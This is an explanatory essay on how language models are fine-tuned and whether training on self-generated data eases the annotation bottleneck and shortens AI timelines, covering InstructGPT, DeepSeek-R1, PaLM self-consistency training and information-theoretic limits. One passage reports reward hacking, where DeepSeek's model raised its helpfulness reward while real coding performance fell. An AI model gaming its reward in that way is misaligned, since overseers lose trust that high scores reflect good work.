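# Self-generated training data, the fine-tuning data bottleneck and the timing of advanced AI

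## How language models are fine-tuned and where human labour enters

Self-generated training data is text that a language model writes and that its developers then use to train the same model further, in place of text they used to buy. Much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from fine-tuning, a late stage of training on a fairly small set of examples or scored attempts. In the early 2020s, companies got many of those examples from crowdworkers, people paid by the piece or the hour to annotate data, usually through an online platform and without needing special expertise. Since 2022, AI forecasters have argued over whether models can take over this work, and how much sooner very capable AI would arrive if they did. People do several different jobs in the training, so a model might take over one and leave the rest to them.

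### Predicting text, then imitating answers

Training begins with pretraining. Developers take a very large collection of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the company pretrained its base model on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. People wrote most of that text, but hardly any of them wrote it to train a model.

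What comes out is a program that continues documents, which is not quite the same as one that answers questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give an example from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time. They asked it, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, and got back three more story assignments. (A list of writing prompts is, after all, a perfectly plausible document.)

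The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue training the model on prompts paired with good responses. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes, the objective is still next-token prediction, so mainly the data changes. In its original form, this is the most laborious kind of annotation, because people have to come up with the prompts and write out the responses.

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, selecting them with a screening test. The contractors' work helped train the InstructGPT models, the standard historical example of human annotation. The supervised training set held 12,725 prompts. Contractors wrote 11,295 of these, because few of OpenAI's customers were sending GPT-3 plain instructions yet, and customers supplied the other 1,430. The total slightly overstates the number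 of distinct instructions, since the team built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the sample cases that went with it. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens, or a couple of lines, for the prompts contractors wrote themselves.

### Ranking answers

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Most everyday requests have no obvious score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives one from people's comparisons of answers. Judging answers in this way usually takes people less work than writing them.

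For InstructGPT, the contractors worked through 33,207 training prompts, and for each they ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so one sitting yielded anything from 6 to 36 comparisons. The team then trained a second model, the reward model, to give a score r(x, y) to any answer y to a prompt x. For each pair in which a contractor preferred answer y₁ to answer y₂, training reduces the quantity

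−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance that a person prefers y₁, and a lead of one point means 73 percent. Reducing the quantity pushes the two scores apart in the direction the person chose.

The contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. The reward model came close to that, correctly predicting 69.6 percent of the choices made by contractors whose rankings it had not trained on.

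In the reinforcement learning step that followed, the model answered prompts from a set of 31,144, all from customers, and the reward model scored the answers. An algorithm raised the probability of the better answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. The method is attractive because nobody has to label anything at this step. A reward model trained on one batch of rankings can keep scoring new answers for as long as it stays accurate.

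In 85 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's. Fine-tuning that model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations a second.) Compute was hardly the obstacle to fine-tuning, which helps explain why someone in 2022 might have seen the supply of human examples as the limit.

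This process is now old, but its stages are still in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes developers in production repeatedly updating the preference data and the reward models. It also lists a model's judgment as a common substitute for a person's, and warns that the judging model's biases may carry over. DeepSeek had a model judge the 66,000 pairs behind its helpfulness scores. Some developers drop the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization.

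The amounts of data have also grown. The recipe for Olmo 3, an open model from 2025, uses 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). That is about 160 times as many supervised examples as InstructGPT used, and too many for a team of 40 contractors to write. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another open recipe, uses no new human annotation. Where no rule can mark an answer, it scores answers with a reward model that others had already released. It still draws on earlier work, since some of its prompts come from an older preference collection.

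### Answers that a program can check

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, usefully distinguishes the methods by what they teach: supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement. In the last method, a fixed rule replaces the reward model. The rule might check whether a final answer matches a known one, or whether code passes tests.

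DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a clean example, because DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. Leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting, a mathematics attempt earned 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not. Training then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

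Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The mean score is 0.25, each right attempt gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes the right ones more likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, the scores don't differ and the model learns nothing about correctness from the question. Training therefore needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. As the model improves, it starts to get the old questions right every time, and they no longer help it learn correctness.

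R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the training run. Nobody wrote worked solutions for it, although the pretraining text already contained a good deal of mathematical reasoning.

Here, people supply the questions and the means of marking the answers. The reasoning questions for DeepSeek-R1, the fuller model that followed, included 26,000 from mathematics exams and competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them machine-made. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. Some of the programming tests combined human and machine work. The contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder do not publish their tests, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write candidate tests for 7,655 problems. It discarded tests that rejected correct submissions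 and selected ones that caught faulty submissions.

A verifier decides whether an output is good enough to learn from. It can be a program, a person, a second model or a majority vote, and these vary in reliability. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness reward model for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. This is an example of reward hacking, in which the model learns to produce outputs that score well without being good. DeepSeek therefore used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps.

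For writing and other open-ended work, some developers now use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that another model applies one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that this extends the method beyond mathematics and code but makes it depend heavily on the verifier's quality. DeepSeek also kept using annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style. A model then imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results.

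### The model's own output and a stronger model's

Instead of paying people for answers, a developer can get them from a model. Any training data that a model or program produces is synthetic data, but which model produced it matters a great deal for forecasting. The survey *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning* describes two early, closely matched projects.

In Self-Instruct, from December 2022, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on data it had generated itself from a seed set of 175 tasks that they and their colleagues had written. GPT-3 produced similar tasks with answers, and the researchers filtered out near-duplicates, which left some 82,000 input-output pairs. Only 54 percent of a sample were valid in every field, but the fine-tuned model beat the original by 33 percent on a benchmark of instruction-following and nearly matched an early InstructGPT.

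Alpaca began from the same 175 tasks, but its new examples came from text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, and were used to train a different, smaller model, LLaMA-7B. This use of one model's outputs to train another is called distillation. Generating the data cost less than $500, but that figure excludes the much larger cost of developing text-davinci-003. That model was a later version of InstructGPT, so Alpaca benefited indirectly from OpenAI's spending on annotation. Distillation can explain how weaker models catch up cheaply, but it cannot by itself explain how the strongest model improves, and the timing of advanced AI depends mostly on that.

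DeepSeek has since used a single dataset for both training on self-generated data and distillation. It sampled solutions from a partly trained version of R1, kept the correct ones, about 600,000, and added some 200,000 examples of other kinds, partly from the training set of its earlier chat model. The samples averaged about 5,400 tokens, and DeepSeek puts the computing cost of creating the data at $10,000. The solutions counted as self-generated when DeepSeek fine-tuned its own base model on them, because they came from a descendant of that base, while fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the same data was distillation. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024 after distillation, compared with 47.0 percent for one of the same size trained with DeepSeek's reinforcement learning and no teacher.

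Training a model on its own output does not always exclude learning from another model. DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in its pretraining collection contained answers from OpenAI's models, so its base model may have learned from them. The term "self-improvement" is also used loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any process that runs repeatedly without continuing human annotation, even if a teacher model or an outside verifier takes part. That definition is reasonable for engineers, but it covers much more than a closed loop, in which every answer, label and piece of feedback comes from the model in training. R1-Zero was not a closed loop, because its training used reference answers.

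### Three ways to run short of data

A data bottleneck exists when the supply of suitable training data limits progress more than compute or ideas do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) describes three kinds of bottleneck, a breakdown it credits to Herbie Bradley. In a quantity bottleneck, developers need more of a kind of data they already have, such as more coding tasks at the same level of difficulty. In a quality bottleneck, the data teach the right skills but demonstrate them poorly, and developers might need, for example, an expert's step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In a coverage bottleneck, the skill does not appear in the data at all. Forethought's examples are operating machines in a factory and the steps of building a financial model, when the dataset has only finished spreadsheets.

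InstructGPT shows why the forms need to be considered separately. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to those of the T0 model 79 percent of the time. Even the version trained only on the 13,000 or so demonstrations did slightly better than both. Ouyang and colleagues think this is largely because the public collections covered the wrong mix of tasks. They leaned towards tasks that are easy to mark automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18 percent of what customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent, so another million examples like those in the public collections would probably not have helped much.

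A model that can generate more data like what it has already seen clearly eases a shortage of quantity. With a good verifier, it may also raise the quality of the data. It is much less clear how far it can improve coverage.

### The question and four answers

In October 2022 a commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to a paper in which a language model had improved by training on its own answers. The commenter concluded that fine-tuning data and compute had both become less of a bottleneck, so advanced AI would come slightly sooner, or much sooner if fine-tuning data had been the main constraint. There are four views on whether this was right. The commenter's view is that self-generated data speeds progress by removing a limit imposed by human annotation. Sceptics reply that such training only draws out what the model already contains, so the gains run out. Others think that the human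 work shifts from writing answers to building the tasks and the checks. One can also accept that the gains are real without changing the forecast, on the grounds that the trend behind it already includes them.

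## The case that training on self-generated data brings advanced AI sooner

The forecast from October 2022 was based on one experiment. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answer each of a set of questions many times. They took the most common answer to each question and fine-tuned PaLM on the reasoning that had led to it. PaLM's scores improved on all six benchmarks used in the training, although the method never used the correct answers.

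### Training on the majority answer

The method begins with chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt opens with a few worked examples, and the model imitates them by writing out its reasoning before it answers. PaLM produced 32 of these solutions, or reasoning paths, for each question. Because a model picks its words partly at random, the paths differ and don't all reach the same answer.

In one of the paper's examples, PaLM has to work out how much Stefan's family spends at a restaurant on a $10 appetizer, four $20 entrees and a 20 percent tip. The paper prints three of the model's attempts. In the first, PaLM adds up the food to get $90 and multiplies by 1.2 to get $108. In the second, it leaves out the appetizer, adds a $16 tip to $80 and gets $96. In the third, it adds an $18 tip to $90 and also gets $108. Because two of the three attempts end at $108, the method keeps those two and discards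 the other.

In symbols, if the 32 paths end in the answers y₁ to y₃₂, the method picks

ỹ = argmax over y of Σⱼ 1(yⱼ = y)

where 1(yⱼ = y) is 1 if path j reached the answer y and 0 if it did not. That is just a count of votes, and the answer with the most votes wins even if it has fewer than half. The technique goes by the name of self-consistency. Xuezhi Wang, one of the paper's authors, had introduced it with others earlier in 2022 as a way to get better answers out of a model without training it. The new step was to train on the winning paths.

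Before doing so, the team wrote each surviving path in four formats. Two of these had the full reasoning as the target and two had only the final answer, and each kind came both with and without examples in front of the question. The mixture should keep the model from becoming attached to one style of prompt. With 32 paths and four formats, one question can yield up to 128 training examples, and 5,000 questions up to 640,000. (The real number is lower, because the vote discards some paths.)

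The method never checks answers against a key, so if the most common answer is wrong, the model trains on bad reasoning. It therefore depends on wrong answers being scattered. There are many ways to get a sum wrong, and they mostly lead to different numbers. Suppose PaLM had got the restaurant bill right in 12 of 32 attempts and spread the other 20 over ten different wrong totals. The correct total, $108, would still be the most common answer, even though most attempts failed. But if 15 attempts had left out the appetizer, $96 would be the most common answer, and that mistake would go into the training set 15 times.

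Huang and colleagues checked how much of a problem this was by comparing the votes on one training set with the known answers. They defined confidence as the winning answer's share of the 32 votes, and more confident answers were more often right. The method keeps every path that reached the winning answer, so an answer with 30 votes contributes 30 paths to the training data, while one with 8 votes contributes only 8. This reduces the share of the training data that comes from doubtful answers.

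### What PaLM gained

The six benchmarks were GSM8K, which contains school math problems; DROP, which tests reading comprehension involving numbers; ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which contain multiple-choice science questions; and two parts of ANLI, where the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. Accuracy is in percent, first for a single path and then for a vote over 32 paths.

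| Benchmark | Single path, before | Single path, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 | 73.5 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 65.3 | 64.5 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 67.9 |

On GSM8K, a single reasoning path from the trained model did nearly as well as a vote over 32 paths from the original model, and on OpenBookQA and both parts of ANLI it did better. After training, the model could therefore get most of the benefit of voting from a single path. A later theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, calls this kind of gain "sharpening" and treats it as a way to do computation once, during training, instead of repeating it for every question.

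Using voting again on the trained model also improved its scores. The voting scores may slightly overstate the gain from training, because the team chose the trained model's sampling temperature (the setting for randomness) after comparing four values on GSM8K and DROP, while the original model used a value from earlier work. The single-path scores don't have this problem, and on GSM8K they improved more than the voting scores did.

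Most of that improvement came from the written reasoning. When the team trained PaLM on final answers alone, its single-path score on GSM8K rose to 61.6 percent, less than a third of the full gain. This supports the argument about annotation, because people take much longer to write a worked solution than a bare answer.

The team then trained one model on questions from all six benchmarks and tested it on others, where it improved every time. The biggest gains were on ANLI-A1, from 68.8 to 79.2 percent, and on the two versions of MNLI, which rose from 72.0 and 74.0 to about 82. Both resemble the ANLI questions it had practised on. Arithmetic problems from a set called SVAMP went from 79.0 to 82.8. Three other tests, which Huang and colleagues describe as significantly different from the training tasks, moved less: algebra questions by 3.2 points, yes-or-no questions that combine several facts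 by 2.5, and an inference test called RTE by 1.0. So the improvement did carry over, but a good part of it went to close relatives of the practised tasks. (The pattern isn't perfectly clean, as RTE also asks whether one statement follows from another.)

These scores are old, and come from tests that were hard for the models of 2022. By 2025, DeepSeek's R1-Zero was learning competition mathematics from its own attempts, though these were graded against reference answers rather than by a vote.

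### What people still supplied

People wrote the questions, as well as eight worked examples for the GSM8K prompts and four for the OpenBookQA prompts. Those examples are very little writing compared with what contractors produced for InstructGPT. The questions are the larger contribution, and the team tried to do without most of them.

"Large Language Models Can Self-Improve" took ten real GSM8K questions and prompted PaLM with random sequences of them to write new ones. It kept the new questions on which PaLM's answers strongly agreed. After training on these, PaLM scored 66.2 percent using a single reasoning path per question, a gain of 9.7 points, compared with 17.0 points from training on the real questions. The generated questions therefore produced about 57 percent of the gain from real ones, or 48 percent when PaLM's answers were chosen by majority vote across several paths.

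The worked examples were easier to replace. When told to think step by step, PaLM wrote its own. With these in the prompt, it scored 74.2 percent on GSM8K in a vote among 40 sampled answers, compared with 74.4 percent with the human-written examples. The small gap is surprising because PaLM is right only 43 percent of the time when it answers questions with only the step-by-step instruction. The team guesses that variety made up for the errors, since the prompts used 80 different model-written examples in place of the eight human ones.

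That second test used only prompting, without fine-tuning, and the paper contains no run in which PaLM wrote both the questions and the examples and then trained on the result. Sun, Chen and colleagues later went further in *The Self-Improvement Paradox* with Crescent, a framework in which a model generates questions and answers without seed data or help from another model.

The team never fine-tuned PaLM on human-written solutions to the same questions, which is a more serious gap for judging how much annotation the method replaces. The closest comparison is on DROP, where the self-trained PaLM scored 83.0 percent and the best earlier system, which had trained on the human answers, scored 84.9. The difference is small, but the two systems differed in other ways too, so it is only a rough guide to how much accuracy is lost by doing without labels.

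### From the result to a forecast

The paper first appeared anonymously, though a reader correctly guessed from the number of parameters that it came from Google. About a week later, somebody posted the abstract to LessWrong as potentially very important. The commenter who made the forecast first explained why the method might work even though no outside information enters the training apart from the prompts. The commenter suggested that the model starts with an inconsistent picture of the world, and that training on majority answers makes that picture consistent. If the picture was roughly right to begin with, making it consistent will probably also make it more accurate.

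The commenter then drew some conclusions, calling them weak. Set out as an argument, they run:

1. Model output can partly replace the fine-tuning data that crowdworkers or students would otherwise have made, so this data is less of a bottleneck.
2. A self-improved model needs about ten times fewer parameters for the same performance, so compute is less of a bottleneck too.
3. Many other researchers will now try to copy the method or improve on it.
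4. Timelines are therefore slightly shorter, and much shorter if most of the data bottleneck lies in fine-tuning data.

The last step has two parts because removing a delay can't save more time than the delay takes up. Suppose, for illustration, that developers need two years to get from one generation of models to the next, and that waiting for annotators takes up a tenth of that time. Eliminating the wait would save about ten weeks at most. If the wait takes up most of the two years, eliminating it could save more than a year. The commenter didn't claim to know which case is true. The modest conclusion doesn't depend on the answer, but it does require that annotation cause at least some delay.

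The second premise is the weakest as it stands. The tenfold figure probably comes from a side experiment in which smaller versions of PaLM trained on the largest one's solutions and then beat models roughly eight times their size without this training. This is distillation, which requires building the largest model first. Another saving in the paper is easier to defend. After training, a vote over 5 paths beat the original model's vote over 32, with less than a sixth of the sampling. This mainly saves compute in using a model, although it also saves compute in building one when developers use models to write training data.

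### A stronger version of the argument

The comment was a quick reaction to a new paper, and the same material supports a better case. To get twice as many worked solutions from people, a company needs roughly twice as many hours of their time, and it has to find and train them first. With the voting method, a company that already has the questions can get more solutions by running the model for longer. Questions without solutions are also easier to find than questions with them, and PaLM could write usable questions itself from ten examples.

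The method also seems to work better as models improve. The team got only small gains when it tried the method on UL2, a smaller public model, and suggested that larger models have more to draw on. A later paper, *Mind the Gap* (Song et al., 2025), supports this. It tested several model families and tied self-improvement to the "generation-verification gap", roughly how far a model's ability to judge answers exceeds its ability to produce them. It found that one version of this gap grows steadily with the compute used in pretraining.

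If that continues to hold, self-generated data would get better as models improve. Human annotation gets harder to buy over the same period, because fewer people are qualified to write something the model can learn from. Self-generated data would then be at its best when human annotation is scarcest, so a forecaster who had expected annotation to increasingly slow progress would have to remove that slowdown from the forecast.

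Another reader in the thread thought smaller AI companies would benefit. Chinchilla, a DeepMind result from earlier in 2022, had shown that developers should train their models on much more text. This seemed to favour companies with huge private collections of data, such as the owners of YouTube or Facebook Messenger. If models could reliably produce their own data, a company like Anthropic, which had no such collection, could keep up. One might add that more companies at the frontier would mean more competition and more experiments, which could bring advanced AI sooner even if no single company moved faster.

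I doubt that this last point gets much support from the experiment, and the comment about smaller companies has a fairly basic problem.

Chinchilla concerned the text used in pretraining, while PaLM was producing examples for fine-tuning. Solved arithmetic problems cannot replace a missing archive of video transcripts or messages. The weak results on UL2 also suggest that the method favours whoever already has the largest model.

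The first premise needs a restriction too. Voting works when answers are short enough to match exactly, like $108 or option (b). If 32 attempts produce 32 different poems, no poem gets more than one vote. Most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted was open-ended in this way, so voting could not do a large part of the crowdworkers' job. Self-Instruct, two months later, did cover open-ended instructions, but it could not use voting, and many of its examples were flawed. The evidence from 2022 therefore supports the word "partly" in the premise.

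### Objections in the thread

One reader complained that the paper had given a new name to semi-supervised learning, an old technique in which a model trains on a small labelled set, labels more data itself, and then trains on the labels it is more confident in. The reader cited a 2019 image classifier that learned from its own averaged predictions, and noted that a search for "semi-supervised learning" returned 174,000 results. Another reader mentioned AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Its developers used it to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions, and retrained the system from scratch on a mixture of these and known structures, and its accuracy improved considerably.

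Someone replied that semi-supervised methods start from some correct labels and that this method uses none. That is true of the fine-tuning data, but the worked examples in the prompts contain human answers. The non-anonymous version of the paper also has a paragraph on self-training, which means training a model on its own labels. It presents the combination of written reasoning and voting as the new part, which seems fair.

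The age of the idea affects the forecast, though it doesn't make the scores any less real. Forethought describes software progress as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. If self-training had been contributing to that progress for years, a forecaster who extrapolated the trend was already counting on more of it, and one more success gave little reason to move the date. The commenter could answer that self-training had now reached written reasoning, where human examples are expensive, and that the earlier trend included little self-training of that kind.

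Another reader noticed that the paper had no second round. Model-written questions produced smaller gains than real ones, but the reader thought this hardly mattered if the process could be repeated without human help. If repeating it works, the case for much shorter timelines is considerably stronger, since a single round gives only one improvement. One result is discouraging. After training, PaLM gave its best voting results at a temperature of 1.2, up from 0.7, and the team believes this is because its answers had become less varied, which would leave less disagreement for a second vote to resolve.

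The word "self-improvement" also caused some confusion. One reader pointed out that people who worried about AI safety in the 2010s had used it for an AI that redesigns its own architecture. PaLM did not redesign its architecture. People designed the procedure, chose the benchmarks and ran the training, so the result is not evidence that AI had begun to take over AI research.

The most fundamental objection came from a reader who compared the method to letting a schoolchild learn mathematics by practising whatever the child already feels confident about. The child might neglect the skills that need work, or get steadily better at doing something wrong. Another reader answered that a learner only needs to be able to tell good attempts from bad ones. Small children learn to stack blocks without a teacher, and mathematicians can check their own proofs.

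Both of those examples involve a check that doesn't depend on the learner's opinion. The tower falls over whatever the child thinks, and a formal proof either follows the rules or breaks them. PaLM could check its answers only by whether its own attempts agreed. *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), posted on the same forum in May, had already discussed this difficulty when it considered training models on their own filtered output. harsimony argues that the quality of the filter limits how far the model can improve. If the filter can't tell very good stories from extremely good ones, the model improves only until the filter can no longer distinguish between its stories. A vote reaches that limit when all 32 attempts at a question give the same answer, because there is then nothing to filter out, even if the answer is wrong.

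## The case that a model cannot teach itself what it does not know

When PaLM voted on its own answers, nothing from outside the model entered the training except the questions and a few worked examples. Sceptics build a general argument on this:

1. What a model writes depends on its weights (another word for its parameters), the prompt and chance.
2. No way of processing these, training included, can add information about the world to what they already contain.
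3. So a model that trains on its own writing ends up with no more information about the world than it started with.

Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, gave an example in a 2022 comment on harsimony's post. The gender of a French noun is largely arbitrary, so a model that got no hint of it in pretraining can't work it out by reasoning. If such a model answers "masculine" half the time, taking the majority of a thousand answers is no better than tossing a coin. Training on the majority answer would make the model give that answer every time, without making it more likely to be right.

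### The data processing inequality

The second step rests on a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, I(X; Z), the number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. For example, if X is a noun's gender and both genders are equally likely at first, the model's weights, Z, contain one bit about X when they determine the gender and zero bits when they leave the odds at fifty-fifty.

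Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to self-training. Let X be whatever the model ought to learn, Z its weights, D the text it writes, and Z′ its weights after training on D. These form a chain, X → Z → D → Z′, in which each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. For any such chain,

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z)

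The proof is short. There are two ways to add up what the old and new weights together reveal about X:

I(X; Z) + I(X; Z′ | Z) = I(X; Z′) + I(X; Z | Z′)

The vertical bar means "given". The new weights were computed from the old ones and some random numbers, so they add no information about X beyond what the old ones contain, and the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(X; Z′) can't exceed I(X; Z). Random sampling doesn't help, because random numbers contain no information about French grammar.

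The chain leaves out the prompts. PaLM's questions contained some information about school mathematics, so the limit for that experiment is the combined information in the weights and the questions. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) comes closer to a closed loop because its models write their own problems from broad topic descriptions. They still improve, although the experiments cover only small models. According to the paper, the method can only amplify knowledge the model already has.

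Li and colleagues go further and call decline the predicted result of a closed loop. That doesn't follow from the theorem alone, which allows the information to stay the same. They add that limited samples and training errors will cause some loss in practice, which is plausible, but losing information doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy rises for several rounds of self-training before it falls, and the inequality alone cannot explain the rise.

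### Ability can grow when information does not

The rules of chess fit on a page, and they determine the best move in every position. In the sense that matters for the inequality, someone who has only read the rules already has all the information about good play. They will still lose to a strong player, because finding the best move takes an enormous amount of computation. A program that practises against itself can become much stronger without learning any new facts about chess.

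*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which reached superhuman strength using the rules but no human games. The paper traces the puzzle to classical information theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power, and so gains nothing by working something out. It proposes a different measure, epiplexity, of how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data.

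The researchers tested the idea on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and change step by step under a fixed rule. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 is simple, so the models soon predicted the last row perfectly and had little to learn. Rule 30 scrambled the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. Under rule 54, they improved slowly and learned a good deal of structure. In all three cases, the first row and the rule completely determine the last row, so by the classical measure the last row contains no new information.

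So computation alone can produce data worth learning from, depending on the computation. The program that runs the automaton makes no mistakes, but a language model's written reasoning can be wrong, and then the training data is wrong too. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) acknowledges that more computation can improve access to information already present. The sceptic's conclusion therefore holds for facts like the gender of nouns, but it is much weaker for skills like arithmetic, where the rules are already in the weights and the difficulty is applying them reliably.

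### Making good answers more likely

If self-training adds no information, some other process has to explain PaLM's gains. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* offers one with its account of sharpening. The idea is that a model may contain a good answer and rate it highly, yet seldom produce it. Self-training shifts the model towards the answers it rates highest:

π̂(x) ≈ argmax over y of r(y | x)

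Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and π̂ is the sharpened model. The self-reward, r, is a score that comes entirely from the original model. The simplest self-reward is the logarithm of the probability that the original model assigns to the whole answer.

A model can easily fail to produce its own most probable answer because it writes one token at a time. Suppose an answer has two words, and the model gives the first word A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.3. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. Picking the likelier word at each step leads to A and misses the most probable answer. Checking every combination is feasible for two words but not for hundreds, although scoring any one finished answer remains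 easy.

Sharpening needs the good answer to turn up in the samples. The paper measures how rare that answer is with a coverage coefficient, the average over prompts of one divided by the probability of the model's top-rated answer. If that answer appears once in a million attempts, the coefficient is a million. For methods that only sample from the original model and score the results, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the coefficient. A version based on reinforcement learning can avoid this in favourable cases by exploring unusual answers.

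The account also assumes that the answers a model assigns high probability tend to be correct, which no theorem guarantees. The paper tested this assumption by drawing 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across a range of models and tasks, this often gave better results than choosing the most probable token at each step. Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, assigned noticeably higher probability to its correct solutions to mathematics problems than to its wrong ones.

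### A vote among three answers

Majority voting is also a kind of sharpening, with agreement between samples as the self-reward. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and the model gives the right one 40 percent of the time and each wrong one 30 percent of the time. As the number of attempts grows, the shares of the vote approach these percentages, so the right answer almost always wins.

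If we swap two of the numbers, so that a wrong answer has 0.4 and the right one has 0.3, the same vote favours the wrong answer. The table gives the approximate chance that the right answer wins, with ties broken at random.

| Attempts | Right answer leads (0.4) | Wrong answer leads (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% |
| 32 | 63% | 18% |
| 100 | 82% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

The model cannot distinguish between the two columns, because in both cases one answer gets 40 percent of the votes and the other two get 30 percent each. The votes don't show which answer is true. Training on the winner increases the model's confidence in it, whether it is right or wrong. *On-Policy Self-Training* reports the same weakness in its own method, which checks answers for consistency and so lets consistent errors into the training data.

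Voting can still raise the average score. Suppose the right answer leads on 70 of 100 questions of this sort. Single attempts get about 37 right (40 percent of the 70 plus 30 percent of the other 30), while a model trained to give the winner of a very large vote gets 70. The model gains 33 questions without any new information. It even loses some information, because on the other 30 questions it used to give the right answer three times in ten and now hardly ever does. If the right answer had led on only 30 of the 100, the score would have fallen from 33 to 30.

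PaLM's gains suggest that its most common answer was correct for most of its questions. If a model had learned popular misconceptions about a subject from the web, its most common answer would often be wrong.

### When judging is easier than producing

A model doesn't have to rely on votes. It can also read its own answers and judge them, which helps if it is a better judge than writer. Song et al. measure the benefit with the generation-verification gap. For a model f that writes answers and a model g that judges them,

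gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

J is the average true score of a set of answers, and û_g is the score the judge gives each answer. The function w turns the judge's score into a weight, which in the simplest case is 1 to keep the answer and 0 to discard it. The gap is therefore how much the judge's filtering raises the average true score. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers, of which 40 are right. As a judge, it then keeps 30 of the right answers and 20 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 50 it keeps, 60 percent are right, up from 40 percent, so the gap is 20 percentage points. The judge made 30 mistakes but was still useful, because it accepted a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. If it had accepted half of each, the gap would have been zero. Song et al. also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question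 by the room left for improvement, and this is the version that grew with pretraining compute.

A model needs more than a positive gap to improve. Its answers must also vary in quality, so that filtering can select better ones, and training must reproduce the quality of the filtered set. If training falls short of that quality by at most ε, the model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

A model may be unable to check its own answers even on a task where people find checking much easier than solving. A person can check a finished sudoku in a minute but may need an hour to solve one. Song et al. gave 288 small sudokus to four models of the Qwen-2 family. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved about 9 percent of the puzzles, and filtering its own answers raised the share that were correct to about 26 percent. The three smaller models gained almost nothing from filtering, because they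 couldn't follow the rules reliably enough to check an answer.

Song et al. tested models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection. The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41 percent correctly, and filtering its answers improved this by less than a third of a percentage point. No Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point. Song et al. think that a fact either was in a model's training data or wasn't, and that having the model re-examine its answer adds very little information.

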